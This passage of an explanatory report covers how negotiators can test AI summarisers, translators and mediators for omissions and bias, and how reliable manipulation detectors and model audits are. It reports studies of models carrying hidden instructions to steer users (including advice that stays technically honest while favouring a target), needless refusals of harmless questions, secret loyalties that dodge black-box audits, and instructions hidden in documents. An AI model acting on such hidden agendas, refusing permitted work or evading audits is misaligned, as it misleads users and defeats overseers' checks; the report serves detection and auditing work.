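One test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in whether they included a chosen fact, often a qualification or quantity. When a summary missing the fact was compared with a randomly chosen complete one, the best entailment checker gave the incomplete summary the more suspicious score 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The new method did so 76 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. But rewording the original without changing its meaning also moved the scores, and correcting for this lowered the result to 59 to 62%. Somebody also has to decide which facts to test, and a negotiator who knew that the Friday deadline was at risk of being left out could simply check the summary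 for it.

A program can learn which facts matter from summaries that people wrote earlier. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) describes one trained on hospital summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. It looks for sentences in a patient's record that clinicians would probably have included but an AI summary lacks. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a system built entirely on language models. We can't tell from the review how many omissions both systems missed. A purchasing department with years of old deal summaries could try the same approach, though its staff may also have left out important facts.

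### When the reader knows only one language

A sender who cannot read the translation can have a machine translate it back into her own language. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) found in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* that this made people more confident in their translations into Czech and Estonian but did not improve the translations.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, found that back-translation helped people judge a translation they could not change. Seventy-two English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether Spanish translations of Covid-19 information were safe to share, and half of the translations were unsafe. One group saw a back-translation, and another saw a table of questions that a model had written from the English text, with the original's answers next to the back-translation's.

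| Help given | Correct without help | Correct with help | Correct with help, unsafe translations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 62% |
| Questions and answers | 66% | 77% | 69% |

Both kinds of help improved people's decisions, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But even with help, people approved about a third of the unsafe translations.

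Back-translation can hide an error because translating the text back may undo it. If a machine turned the French "des territoires occupés" of Resolution 242 back into "occupied territories", an English-speaking drafter would not see that the French had added "the". The method is also little use to the recipient, who usually can't read the sender's language.

Bilingual reviewers can read both versions, but they do not always agree on which errors are serious. When Ki and colleagues asked five of them to judge the translations, their agreement was .449, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept 20 examples with high agreement, so their participants had an easier task than a negotiator would. For an important text, having two reviewers work separately would at least show where the wording is open to dispute.

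### What each check would find in the baker's offer

Stance scoring compares the position a reader would take from each version. It is poor at telling mild positions from strong ones, since GPT-5.4 matched the majority of human readers less than half of the time in a test by Liu and colleagues. Negotiators also write many cautious arguments and sentences with several negations. Liu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes mistook a cautious argument in favour for an argument against, and mishandled sentences with several negations.

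The next table shows what the checks would detect in the café owner's summary if they worked perfectly. The stance score here is for the proposition "The seller is willing to sell the oven for €8,000".

| Change in the summary | Does the original support the summary's claims? | Does the summary contain the original's claims? | Questions written from the original | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
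| Friday deadline missing | Caught only if the checker treats the price as conditional | Caught | Caught if a question covers payment | Missed |
| Earliest delivery date became a promise | Caught | Possibly caught | Caught if a question covers delivery | Missed |
| Preference about trays became a decision | Caught | Caught | Caught if a question covers the trays | Missed |
| "A fair price" added | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
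| Trays moved to the front | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Stance scoring detects none of the changes because the seller is willing to sell at €8,000 in both versions. Scoring the messages on separate propositions about the deadline or the trays might work better, but the checker would have to know which propositions to choose.

None of the checks catches the change of order, because they all break the message into separate claims or questions. Someone reading both versions would probably notice it at once, and this message is short enough for the café owner to read both. A buyer with fifty suppliers could have the software check every message, then read the originals of those it flags and a few others chosen at random.

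Real checkers also make mistakes. Three of the summary's claims go beyond the original: the promised delivery date, the decision about the trays and the "fair price". If a checker has a 67% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it catches all three only about 30% of the time (0.67³).

### Swapping the parties

One way to look for bias is to repeat a party-swap test over many messages. The tester takes a message from one company to another, swaps the two names and changes nothing else. An intermediary that treats the companies alike should produce the same text for both versions, apart from the names.

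Researchers have used this design mostly on decisions about individuals. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) built 3,000 scenarios to test whether changing only irrelevant details, such as an applicant's name, would change a model's decision. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI triage in emergency departments, changed patients' names and genders both together and separately to learn which made the difference. A business test would benefit from varying a company's name and country in the same way.

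The message has to make sense after the swap. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) therefore left out sentences with events or roles that would identify the original person. This requirement rules out much diplomatic correspondence, because a note about Russian troops in Ukraine makes no sense with the country names swapped.

Swapping names also can't reveal that a tool favours sellers in general, because it doesn't change which messages come from the seller. To detect this, the tester needs to compare how much the tool weakens mirrored messages, such as "I can't go below €8,000" from a seller and "I can't go above €8,000" from a buyer. If the tool might favour whoever pays for it, the tester should also submit the messages from each party's account.

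### Sending the message through several systems

A buyer can also give the same letter to several companies' models and look for disagreements. If two summaries mention a Friday deadline and a third does not, she knows what to check in the letter. This helps find individual slips but is a poor test for bias, because models make many of the same mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always pick it.

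*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of .77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of .1 to .3 for human forecasters. If *k* models have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging their answers leaves

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the error variance of a single model. With three models and *r* = .77, this is (1 + 2 × .77) / 3 = .85, so asking three models removes only 15% of the variance. Three independent models would remove 67%.

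Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike. These studies tested exam questions, forecasts and judgements of job applicants, but models from different companies also shift opinions in similar directions when they edit them. If one model makes sellers' letters 0.06 points firmer on some scale and another makes them 0.05 points firmer, their versions differ by only 0.01 points. The shared bias shows up only when someone compares them with the originals.

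The checker can share the bias too. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) used eight models as judges that were not among the 28 systems it tested, so that no model graded its own output. But judges that share biases with the tested systems could still approve their errors.

### Messages with known answers

The safest reference for comparison is an answer that a person has fixed in advance. A tester could write 100 letters that each contain one important condition, run them through the summariser and count how many conditions survive. Even if all 100 do, the true loss rate could be as high as 3%, because at that rate all 100 would survive about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

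The same idea works for testing a checker. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted ten kinds of discrepancy in contracts to produce more than 7,500 altered versions. The leading models of the time often missed subtle discrepancies and had even more trouble explaining what was legally wrong with them. Results on other companies' contracts may not carry over, so a company could plant a few errors in its own old contracts before relying on a checker.

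The tester can run test letters through the system privately, using the same settings as for real letters. Test letters should not go to a real counterpart, who might mistake one for an offer.

### How many messages it takes

Suppose a tester scores each output from 0 to 1 for how firm it sounds. In a party-swap test, the tester scores each message once with Company A as the sender and once with Company B, then subtracts the second score from the first. If the system treats both companies alike, these differences should average close to zero.

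To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average shift of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the tester needs about

*n* = (1.96 + .84)² × (σ / δ)² = 7.84 × (σ / δ)²

messages, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the .84 from the 80% chance. If σ is .2, the numbers are:

| True average shift | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| .10 | 32 |
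| .05 | 126 |
| .02 | 784 |

The parts supplier who exchanges forty messages with a customer's platform has about a 35% chance of detecting a shift of .05. He could reliably detect only a shift of about .09 or more. His real chances are probably lower, because the formula assumes that the messages are independent, and his all concern the same parts and people.

Counting errors has the same problem. If a summariser drops twelve of the seller's conditions and four of the buyer's over a whole negotiation, it looks biased. But if each dropped condition was equally likely to be either party's, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time.

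A tester also needs to know how much outputs vary by chance, because models may answer the same message differently even at settings meant to prevent it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one detail at a time in the profiles of simulated survey respondents and used repeated runs to estimate the chance variation. With 100 profiles, chance alone produced an average apparent effect of about .09 standard deviations. A shift of .02 in the table above is .1 standard deviations, so with 100 messages it would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

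These points favour testing a tool before a negotiation, when there is no deadline or opponent. A company can run hundreds of old letters through the tool in an afternoon, then swap the names in them and repeat the runs. Cost is seldom an obstacle. At the prices Do Rosario and Atef recorded, GPT-6 Astra could check ten claims in each of 784 letters for about $70.

If a tester checks six independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Dividing the 5% by six corrects for this, but detecting a shift of .05 then takes about 194 messages instead of 126. The tester also has to repeat the work whenever the provider updates the model.

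### Why the whole chain needs testing

Many products pass a message through several model calls, and a company may be able to inspect only one of them. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026) shows how misleading inspecting just one could be.

In the July 2026 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol advised fictional users on 25 choices between two products, each better on one of two features that mattered equally to the user. A hidden instruction was to promote one product, even if it was not the best for the user, and invented drawbacks and false urgency were allowed. In the direct version, the model that answered the user received this instruction. In the mediated version, one model call turned the instruction into a motivation and a mood, and a second rewrote the motivation to remove deception and pressure. A third call received the conversation, the mood and the rewritten motivation,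 but not the original instruction, and answered the user.

Li ran every choice with each product as the hidden target, which works like a party swap. The score is the share of replies recommending the target minus the share recommending the other product, so a model that always preferred the same product would score zero overall.

| Version | Recommended the target | Recommended the other product | No overall choice | Score |
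|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.8% | 30.4% | 54.8% | −.156 |
| Mediated | 26.0% | 6.4% | 67.6% | +.196 |

The difference of .352 (95% interval .256 to .448) came mostly from fewer recommendations against the target. More than two-thirds of the mediated replies made no overall choice, so an inspector who read only a few would probably have thought the adviser was even-handed.

In one example, the target was a language course with six more practice drills than its rival but three fewer live sessions. Drills lasted 15 minutes and sessions 30, so the extra drills and the missing sessions each came to 90 minutes. The rewritten motivation listed truthfulness and user autonomy among its principles and required the adviser to disclose the missing sessions. The final reply did so, then recommended the target because six is more than three. An inspector would have found no wrong figures in the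 reply and no lies or threats in the rewritten motivation.

The motivation also called for a strong recommendation of the course, so anyone checking which way it leaned would not have found it neutral. The experiment shows that a system can remove the dishonest tactics from an instruction and still carry out its aim. It doesn't show that a system would preserve a bias without being instructed to, because Li had told the rewriting stage to keep the target. In a negotiation platform, one model call might summarise the other side's offer, another check the summary for fairness and a third recommend a reply. The buyer should therefore test the final recommendation, with each party in turn as the one who stands to gain. This test also suits advice, which has no original to compare it with.

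The results come from one model and 25 invented choices, and they don't show whether people would follow the advice. The versions also differed in other ways besides the rewriting, such as the number of calls. The replies were also hard to judge. A simple program that mostly went by the first product named put the difference at .96 instead of .352 because it counted many conditional answers as recommendations. An automated audit of a negotiation adviser could exaggerate a bias in the same way.

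### Distortion without intent, and intent without distortion

The direct version of Li's experiment gave the model an openly manipulative instruction, but the model's advice leaned against the product it was supposed to promote. An investigator who saw only the advice might have accused the wrong seller. The model may have detected the motive and counteracted it, but the experiment did not test this.

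By contrast, the summary of the baker's letter contains several distortions that do not consistently help anyone. Calling the price fair favours the baker, but leaving out the deadline could make them both lose the sale. Careless summarising explains this better than a deliberate plan does.

Comparison can still narrow down the explanations. Suppose the missing conditions are mostly the seller's when the tester uses the buyer's account, but mostly the buyer's when the tester uses the seller's account. If this pattern holds over a few hundred letters, neither chance nor general carelessness explains it well, and the tester would have good reason to ask the provider for the system's instructions.

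## How reliable are manipulation detectors and model audits?

A recipient who sees only the message that reached them has nothing to compare it with. They can still run a manipulation detector on the message alone, or someone can audit the AI system that produced it.

### How a program labels a message as manipulative

A detector is often a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Researchers also use LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to say whether a text fits a given definition of manipulation. Both depend on human judgement, because researchers need human-labelled examples to train a classifier and to measure how often an LLM judge is right.

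*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an early collection of manipulation labels for 4,000 dialogues between two characters from film scripts. Three students read each dialogue and judged whether a character was using language to influence or control the other's mental state for their own benefit. Their agreement was .596, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Film scenes are written for an audience to follow, and a supplier's email gives its reader much less information to judge by.

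GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 (35%) of the 899 dialogues that all three students had considered harmless. Llama-2-13B, a smaller model, flagged 879 of them. The models tended to mistake swearing and hostility for manipulation. A similar detector might flag the café owner for calling a price an insult but miss an invented deadline in a polite sentence.

GPT-4 Turbo, given no examples, classified 66% of the test dialogues correctly. About 69% of those dialogues were manipulative, so a program that always answered "manipulative" would have done better. Training Llama-2-13B on the dataset raised its accuracy to 77%. These models are old, and newer ones do better on other tests, but a vendor's accuracy figure is still worth comparing with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

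Later datasets draw on more natural speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses reality shows, in which several people talk at once. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including interviews and group discussions. It compares them with LegalCon, an earlier set of 1,038 courtroom exchanges. LegalCon is probably the closest of these datasets to negotiation.

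*DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) has 401 examples of instructions and replies, and covers manipulation by AI systems. Models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 scored between 65% and 90%, and were consistently weak at spotting replies that undermine a user's autonomy. This weakness matters for advice such as the baker's list of options, which left out delivery.

None of these collections is made up of commercial offers or diplomatic notes. A useful collection would need such texts, along with many harmless examples from negotiations, where bluffing and pressure are normal.

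### Why most alarms can be false

Test sets usually contain far more manipulation than ordinary correspondence does. Suppose a company exchanges 10,000 messages and 1% of them, or 100, are manipulative. A detector that catches 90% of these, with a false-positive rate of 5%, produces

- 90 true alarms (90% of 100), and
- 495 false alarms (5% of 9,900).

The detector flags 585 messages, of which 90 are manipulative, so its precision is about 15%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves about ten false alarms and raises precision to 90%.

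Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, give the general formula. If π is the share of messages that are manipulative, then

precision = (detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

The same effect appeared while Wang and colleagues were building their dataset. They ran GPT-4 Turbo over a large archive of film dialogue and checked 1,378 of the exchanges it flagged. Only 464, or 34%, were manipulative. On the finished dataset, which they filtered to contain plenty of manipulation, 79% of the exchanges the same model flagged were manipulative. Different people labelled the exchanges in each case, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the rarity of manipulation in the archive probably explains much of the gap.

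A precision of 15% is far too low to justify an accusation, but it can be good enough for deciding what to read. In the example, a reviewer who checks the 585 flagged messages reads 6% of the correspondence and finds 90 of the 100 manipulative messages, provided she can recognise them.

A company could also look at the total number of alarms. If all 10,000 messages were harmless, the detector would flag about 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. A total of 585 would then be strong evidence that some messages were manipulative, even though most of the individual alarms were false. This works only if the company knows the false-positive rate for its own kind of correspondence. If the rate were 5.9% instead of 5%, harmless messages alone would produce about 590 alarms.

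Very low false-positive rates are hard to verify. To be reasonably confident that a detector's rate is no higher than 0.1%, a tester needs to run it on about 3,000 harmless messages and get no false alarms. The consensus version of Wang and colleagues' dataset has only 899 harmless dialogues.

### Tactics in a game of Diplomacy

A December 2025 study gives a better idea of how well models can label real bargaining. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. Before each round, they exchange private messages, form alliances and make non-binding promises, then submit their moves simultaneously.

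*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages between Diplomacy players into eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages by hand. Three small language models then labelled the same messages, with prompts ranging from a bare question to full instructions with examples.

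The researchers' average agreement with one another was .678 on a similar measure called AC1. On average, the models agreed moderately with the researchers, and more than crowd workers who had labelled the messages for an earlier project did. The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Qwen3-8B did best when it had both instructions and examples. Apologies and compliments were easy to label, while personal thoughts were hard.

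Li and colleagues measured agreement with AC1 because some tactics are rare, and older measures can make agreement on rare labels look misleadingly poor. But AC1 can make it look too good. Suppose two annotators each mark five of 100 messages as apologies, and only two of those messages are the same. They agree on 94 messages, nearly all because both said "no apology", and their AC1 is .93. Yet they agree on only two of the eight messages that either marked as an apology. Anyone choosing a manipulation detector should therefore ask how well it agrees with people on the messages that either the detector or a person flagged.

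Li and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B label the messages from 4,000 online games. For each of the eight tactics, players who used it more tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were weak, from .13 for personal thoughts to .24 for discussing moves. A program given only the tactics and message lengths correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

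Some of this reflects how much people write. After accounting for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, but reassurance and sharing information were associated with losses. A player in trouble may send more reassurance, so the data do not show that reassuring an ally is a mistake.

In the study, language models also wrote replies in 1,000 game situations. Their replies differed noticeably from people's, particularly in offering less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts. Training the models on messages from players who went on to gain centres narrowed the overall difference. A detector that recognised AI influence by its unusual style would therefore become less useful as models learned to bargain like people.

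These labels identify a tactic but not whether it is honest. "I have no plans to attack you" counts as reassurance whether it comes from a loyal ally or from a player who has already decided to attack. In the game Diplomacy, the moves reveal the truth a few minutes or days later. But when a supplier writes that no other customer gets a better price, the buyer may never learn whether that is true.

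### Ten kinds of hidden intention

Srivastav and colleagues tested detectors on replies from AI systems, which makes their study more relevant to intermediaries. They define a hidden intention as a covert agenda in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do, whether someone planted it or it arose in training. They sorted these into ten categories and created examples of each on two topics.

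| Category | What the reply does | First topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedges to avoid any claim that someone could check | AI | Exercise |
| Authority bias | Claims expertise it does not have | Law | Science |
| Safetyism | Refuses harmless questions as unsafe | Pizza | Plants |
| Simulated consensus | Invents agreement among "most people" | Intermittent fasting | Swimming |
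| Unsafe coding | Supplies insecure code | Python | Java |
| Commercial manipulation | Promotes one brand | Cars | Laptops |
| Political manipulation | Promotes extreme views | Immigration (far right) | Equality (far left) |
| Selective personalisation | Flatters users and mirrors their views | Electric cars | Remote work |
| Emotional manipulation | Makes vulnerable users feel guilty | Food | Work |
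| Disinformation and bias | States falsehoods | China | Russia |

Several of these categories would be hard to define in a negotiation. Diplomats use vagueness on purpose, as the drafters of Resolution 242 did, so a detector for the first category would flag some of their most carefully chosen wording.

The researchers first looked for these behaviours in publicly available models. They gave three models five prompts per category, written to bring out the behaviour, and every model showed it at least once. This shows that such replies occur, but not how often. One printed example of commercial manipulation is doubtful, because it comes from a very small model that was asked to choose between two makes of car and called one "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which looks more like a glitch than an attempt to influence the buyer.

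In the main test, two small models answered 4,000 prompts, 400 for each category. Half of the prompts triggered the hidden intention. Three people checked a tenth of the replies, and their majority verdict matched the intended label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

Srivastav and colleagues scored detectors with F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of manipulative texts that a detector catches:

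F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is low. The detector in the 10,000-message example catches 90% of the manipulative messages, but its F1 is only .26 because its precision is 15%.

The classifiers converted each prompt and reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and learned which lists went with manipulation. They did very well on the topic they were trained on, but when the same behaviour appeared in a new topic, F1 fell below .15 for several categories. Every reply in the new-topic test was manipulative, so false positives were impossible, and an F1 of .15 means the classifier caught only about 8% of the replies. The classifiers had largely learned to recognise the topic. They also flagged harmless replies that resembled the manipulative ones, such as a factual answer about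 what extremists believe.

A company that trained a classifier on slanted summaries of delivery disputes could have the same problem when its staff started working on licensing. But the political category was especially difficult because the new examples took a different side as well as covering a different topic.

LLM judges performed better. Srivastav and colleagues tested them in three ways: telling the judge which category to look for, giving it definitions of all ten categories, or asking only whether the reply contained any hidden manipulation. The last column of the table is approximate because it applies the precision formula to the judges' average error rates.

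| Judge | What it was told | False-positive rate | Share missed | F1 | Precision if 1% are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The category | .10 | .12 | .89 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten | .29 | .09 | .83 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Nothing specific | .19 | .20 | .77 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | The category | .11 | .18 | .84 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten | .21 | .18 | .78 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nothing specific | .10 | .27 | .75 | 7% |
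| o3 | The category | .10 | .22 | .81 | 7% |
| o3 | All ten | .13 | .33 | .71 | 5% |
| o3 | Nothing specific | .03 | .52 | .57 | 14% |

The F1 scores come from a test in which half of the replies were manipulative, so they would be a poor guide to choosing a judge for ordinary correspondence. The o3 judge with no specific instructions misses half of the manipulative replies and has the lowest F1 in the table, but it seldom raises a false alarm, so it has the highest precision when manipulation is rare. Giving the judges all ten definitions instead improved their F1, but if only 1% of replies were manipulative, a smaller share of their alarms would be correct.

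Newer models and reasoning models were not reliably better at detecting manipulation. On the unspecific question, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative replies. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of manipulative replies but wrongly flagged 66% of the harmless ones. Srivastav and colleagues also read the written reasoning of one model, QwQ-32B, and found that its reasoning often led it to accept a manipulative reply as harmless.

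They argue that detection will be harder in real use, because their examples were single replies with obvious manipulation. This seems likely for subtle influence spread over a long negotiation. But some of the judges' errors may be less serious than they look. A reply counted as clean could contain a different kind of manipulation from the intended one, and a reader with no definition might reasonably call insecure code a mistake rather than manipulation. The definitions cut o3's misses from 52% to 33%, which is still high.

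### What access to the model adds

An auditor who suspects the system itself can examine its instructions, training data and internal activity as well as its messages. The provider's standing instructions may contain a slanted sentence, as happened with Grok on X. The training data may contain examples that teach the model to favour someone. The model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing each word, may reveal considerations that never appear in its text.

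In 2025, Marks and colleagues compared these kinds of access. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover those objectives. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, recovered hidden objectives.

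A simpler tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes detected models deliberately trained to misbehave when given a particular signal. It is uncertain whether probes would work on a model that had learned to evade them.

A model with a narrow loyalty favours a particular person or organisation only in certain circumstances. Lamerton and Roger found that outside testing rarely exposes such a loyalty when the auditors do not know whom it favours. Checking the training data worked better, but was less effective when suspicious examples made up a smaller share of the data.

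Negotiators have an advantage over a general auditor because they can usually list who might benefit from a biased model: the other party, the model's provider, and perhaps a large customer or a government. They can then test the model for favouritism towards each one. But they still can't tell from the list when the favouritism appears. A model that favours one supplier only in contracts above €1 million would pass every test on small orders.

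An auditor with access to a model can still miss bias that comes from outside it, such as from a customer's settings or a sentence hidden in a tender. An audit therefore has to include the product's instructions, its saved memories and the documents it reads, as well as the model.

Few negotiators could arrange a model audit themselves. A small supplier who receives proposals through a customer's platform, for example, cannot inspect the model and may not know which one it is. Models that developers release for download can be easier to examine, because anyone with the skill and equipment can study their internal activity, but their training data often remain private.

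### What developers test

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published by Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret instruction to push them one way. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could back it with an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

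In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques. In another, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments and never talked to the model, so the comparison shows what effect the conversation had beyond that of biased information.

An LLM judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulation techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. The 8.8% fits an earlier finding by Contro and colleagues, cited in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), that manipulation often appears even under seemingly harmless prompts. However, this lower figure is more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies,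 more than half of the 8.8% could be false alarms.

The additional techniques had little effect. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model changed people's opinions more than the cards did, and the versions did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion, while disparaging other groups was associated with larger ones. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to estimate a system's influence. A detector that relies on it could miss messages that change readers' minds while flagging ones that put them off.

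The model influenced investment decisions most and health decisions least. People in India also responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one field does not predict results in another, which is a good reason not to apply any of these figures to procurement or diplomacy.

Cheaper evaluations replace human participants with simulated ones. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models in 1,000 conversations covering 15 manipulation strategies, with one model playing the user and another judging. Such tests can compare models quickly, but they cannot show whether a person would have changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in simulated conversations than in those with real people, so simulated tests may exaggerate how often models use these techniques with real people.

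AI companies differ in how much weight they give manipulation. Google's safety framework now has a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion outside the company's main framework for severe risks. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse, though it may have changed this policy since. The start-up Gray Swan has launched an independent tracker that includes a benchmark for manipulative "dark patterns", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which gives no scores for that benchmark.

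None of these published evaluations is known to test a model that mediates between two people, though other developers' 2026 evaluations may. Akbulut and colleagues say they studied one person talking to one model and only partly address the manipulation of groups. A test of one-to-one persuasion cannot replace a test of mediation. For example, a biased mediator in the jersey dispute could favor one side without using any of the eight techniques.

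A suitable test would extend the party swap to mediators. Each mediator would handle the same disputes twice, with secret instructions to favour one side the first time and the other side the second. Researchers would then compare what each party received and check whether anyone had noticed the bias. Professional negotiators would be the best participants, but students bargaining over a used oven would still provide evidence that current evaluations lack.

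## What protections and legal remedies do negotiating parties have?

Negotiators who cannot test an AI intermediary can still organise their talks so that an error or bias does less damage. Most ways of doing this predate AI. The law can also help afterwards, mainly if they have kept good records.

### Safeguards during the talks

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
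| Each side uses its own interpreter or model | An intermediary loyal to the other side | A second fee, slower talks, and another provider that sees the messages | Long diplomatic practice, but no known experiment |
| The original accompanies every translation or summary | Dropped conditions and altered tone | Reading time, and the original may reveal more than its author wants | Tests of comparison tools, but not of negotiators using them |
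| The parties read the terms back to each other | Missing or misunderstood terms | A few minutes, and the risk of reopening a settled point | No known test with AI intermediaries |
| People draft the binding text | Added claims and changes in strength | Hours of skilled work | Indirect, from experiments on opinion writing |
| Both sides keep a log | Disputes about what the system wrote | Confidentiality | No known test |
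| Each side discloses its use of AI | Readers who credit the AI's wording to the sender | Perhaps some trust | Warnings to AI users have mostly failed, and disclosure to a counterpart seems untested |

Using separate models protects each party better against a disloyal system than against mistakes that both models make, because models from different companies share many biases. Even a loyal system or interpreter can be inaccurate, as the disputed interpreting in Moscow showed.

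Repeating the terms back in one's own words is probably the cheapest safeguard for a small deal. If the café owner telephones the baker and says, "So that's €8,000 with delivery, and I can pay at the end of the month", she will correct any mistake at once. But if they share no language and he sends the sentence through the same translator, the system may reverse its own error when translating back, and neither of them will notice.

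In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, writing the first draft without AI roughly halved the distortion. For a long contract, a reasonable compromise is for people to write the price, dates, conditions and every "shall" or "may" themselves, and let a model help with the rest.

A useful log contains each original message, the system's version of it, the standing instructions and the model version. An adviser's log also contains its user's reservation point, so no negotiator will want to share it. She can keep the log private and give the other side only a hash, a short code that a program computes from the file. Changing even one comma would produce a different code, so she can later prove that she has not altered the file. The hash does not prove that the log was complete. Mediation is harder because the mediator's log contains what each party said in confidence, and only an outside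 auditor could read all of it without breaching that confidence.

Recipients know what to check and which text is binding if the disclosure reads, "This is a machine translation from Italian, the original is attached, and only the original binds us." A disclosure that reads only "We use AI" is too vague to help them much.

### Government-run models

A ministry that uses a commercial model has to trust the company with its drafts and its interests. At a Harvard panel in February 2026, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that governments would use their own AI for sensitive negotiations, one that would not upload their data to an unknown company or serve anyone's profit, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*. His example was Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025 along with documentation of its training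 data. Carmem Domingues, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that a company might take advertising money from a foreign adversary, and that users would probably never learn how this affected the answers.

A public model would still learn from much the same internet text as other models and could pick up the same leanings. It could also follow an instruction hidden in the other side's document. Schneier himself warned that any AI that makes recommendations to a government "will be hacked", and said that Russia already tries to manipulate training data.

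The other government would also have little reason to trust a state-run model, so such a model works better as a private adviser than as a mediator. For mediation, two governments could agree on an open model and public instructions, then each run its own copy on the same messages and compare the results. They would at least know that neither had secretly changed the instructions, although a bias in the model would appear in both copies.

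### What professional bodies ask for

Mediators have had their own guidance since June 2025, when the International Bar Association published its *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025). They suggest uses for AI, subject to safeguards. Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot* says they include a sample statement for telling the parties about AI use. Slides on the website of UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on trade law, describe them as the first dedicated instrument for AI in mediation. The guidelines cover neutrality, confidentiality and the parties' autonomy, but are voluntary.

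Most other guidance concerns arbitration, as Slaw's *AI and ADR Neutrals* (2026) points out. An arbitrator decides the case, while a mediator only helps the parties settle it. The arbitration rules are fairly relaxed about disclosure:

- Under the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's guidelines of 2024, disclosure "is not required as a general matter", according to Axinn's *Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center Issues AI Guidelines*. The guidelines apply only if the parties, the tribunal or the institution adopt them.
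- The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators leaves parties' private use of AI alone unless it is likely to "interfere with the proceedings and the integrity of the arbitration process". Arbitrators can then require disclosure, as the law firm Wiggin explains. The institute also offers a draft agreement on AI use that parties can sign at the outset.

Ciarb's *From Algorithms to Awards* says it is impossible to measure how common AI is in arbitration, because the proceedings are confidential and nobody has to disclose using it.

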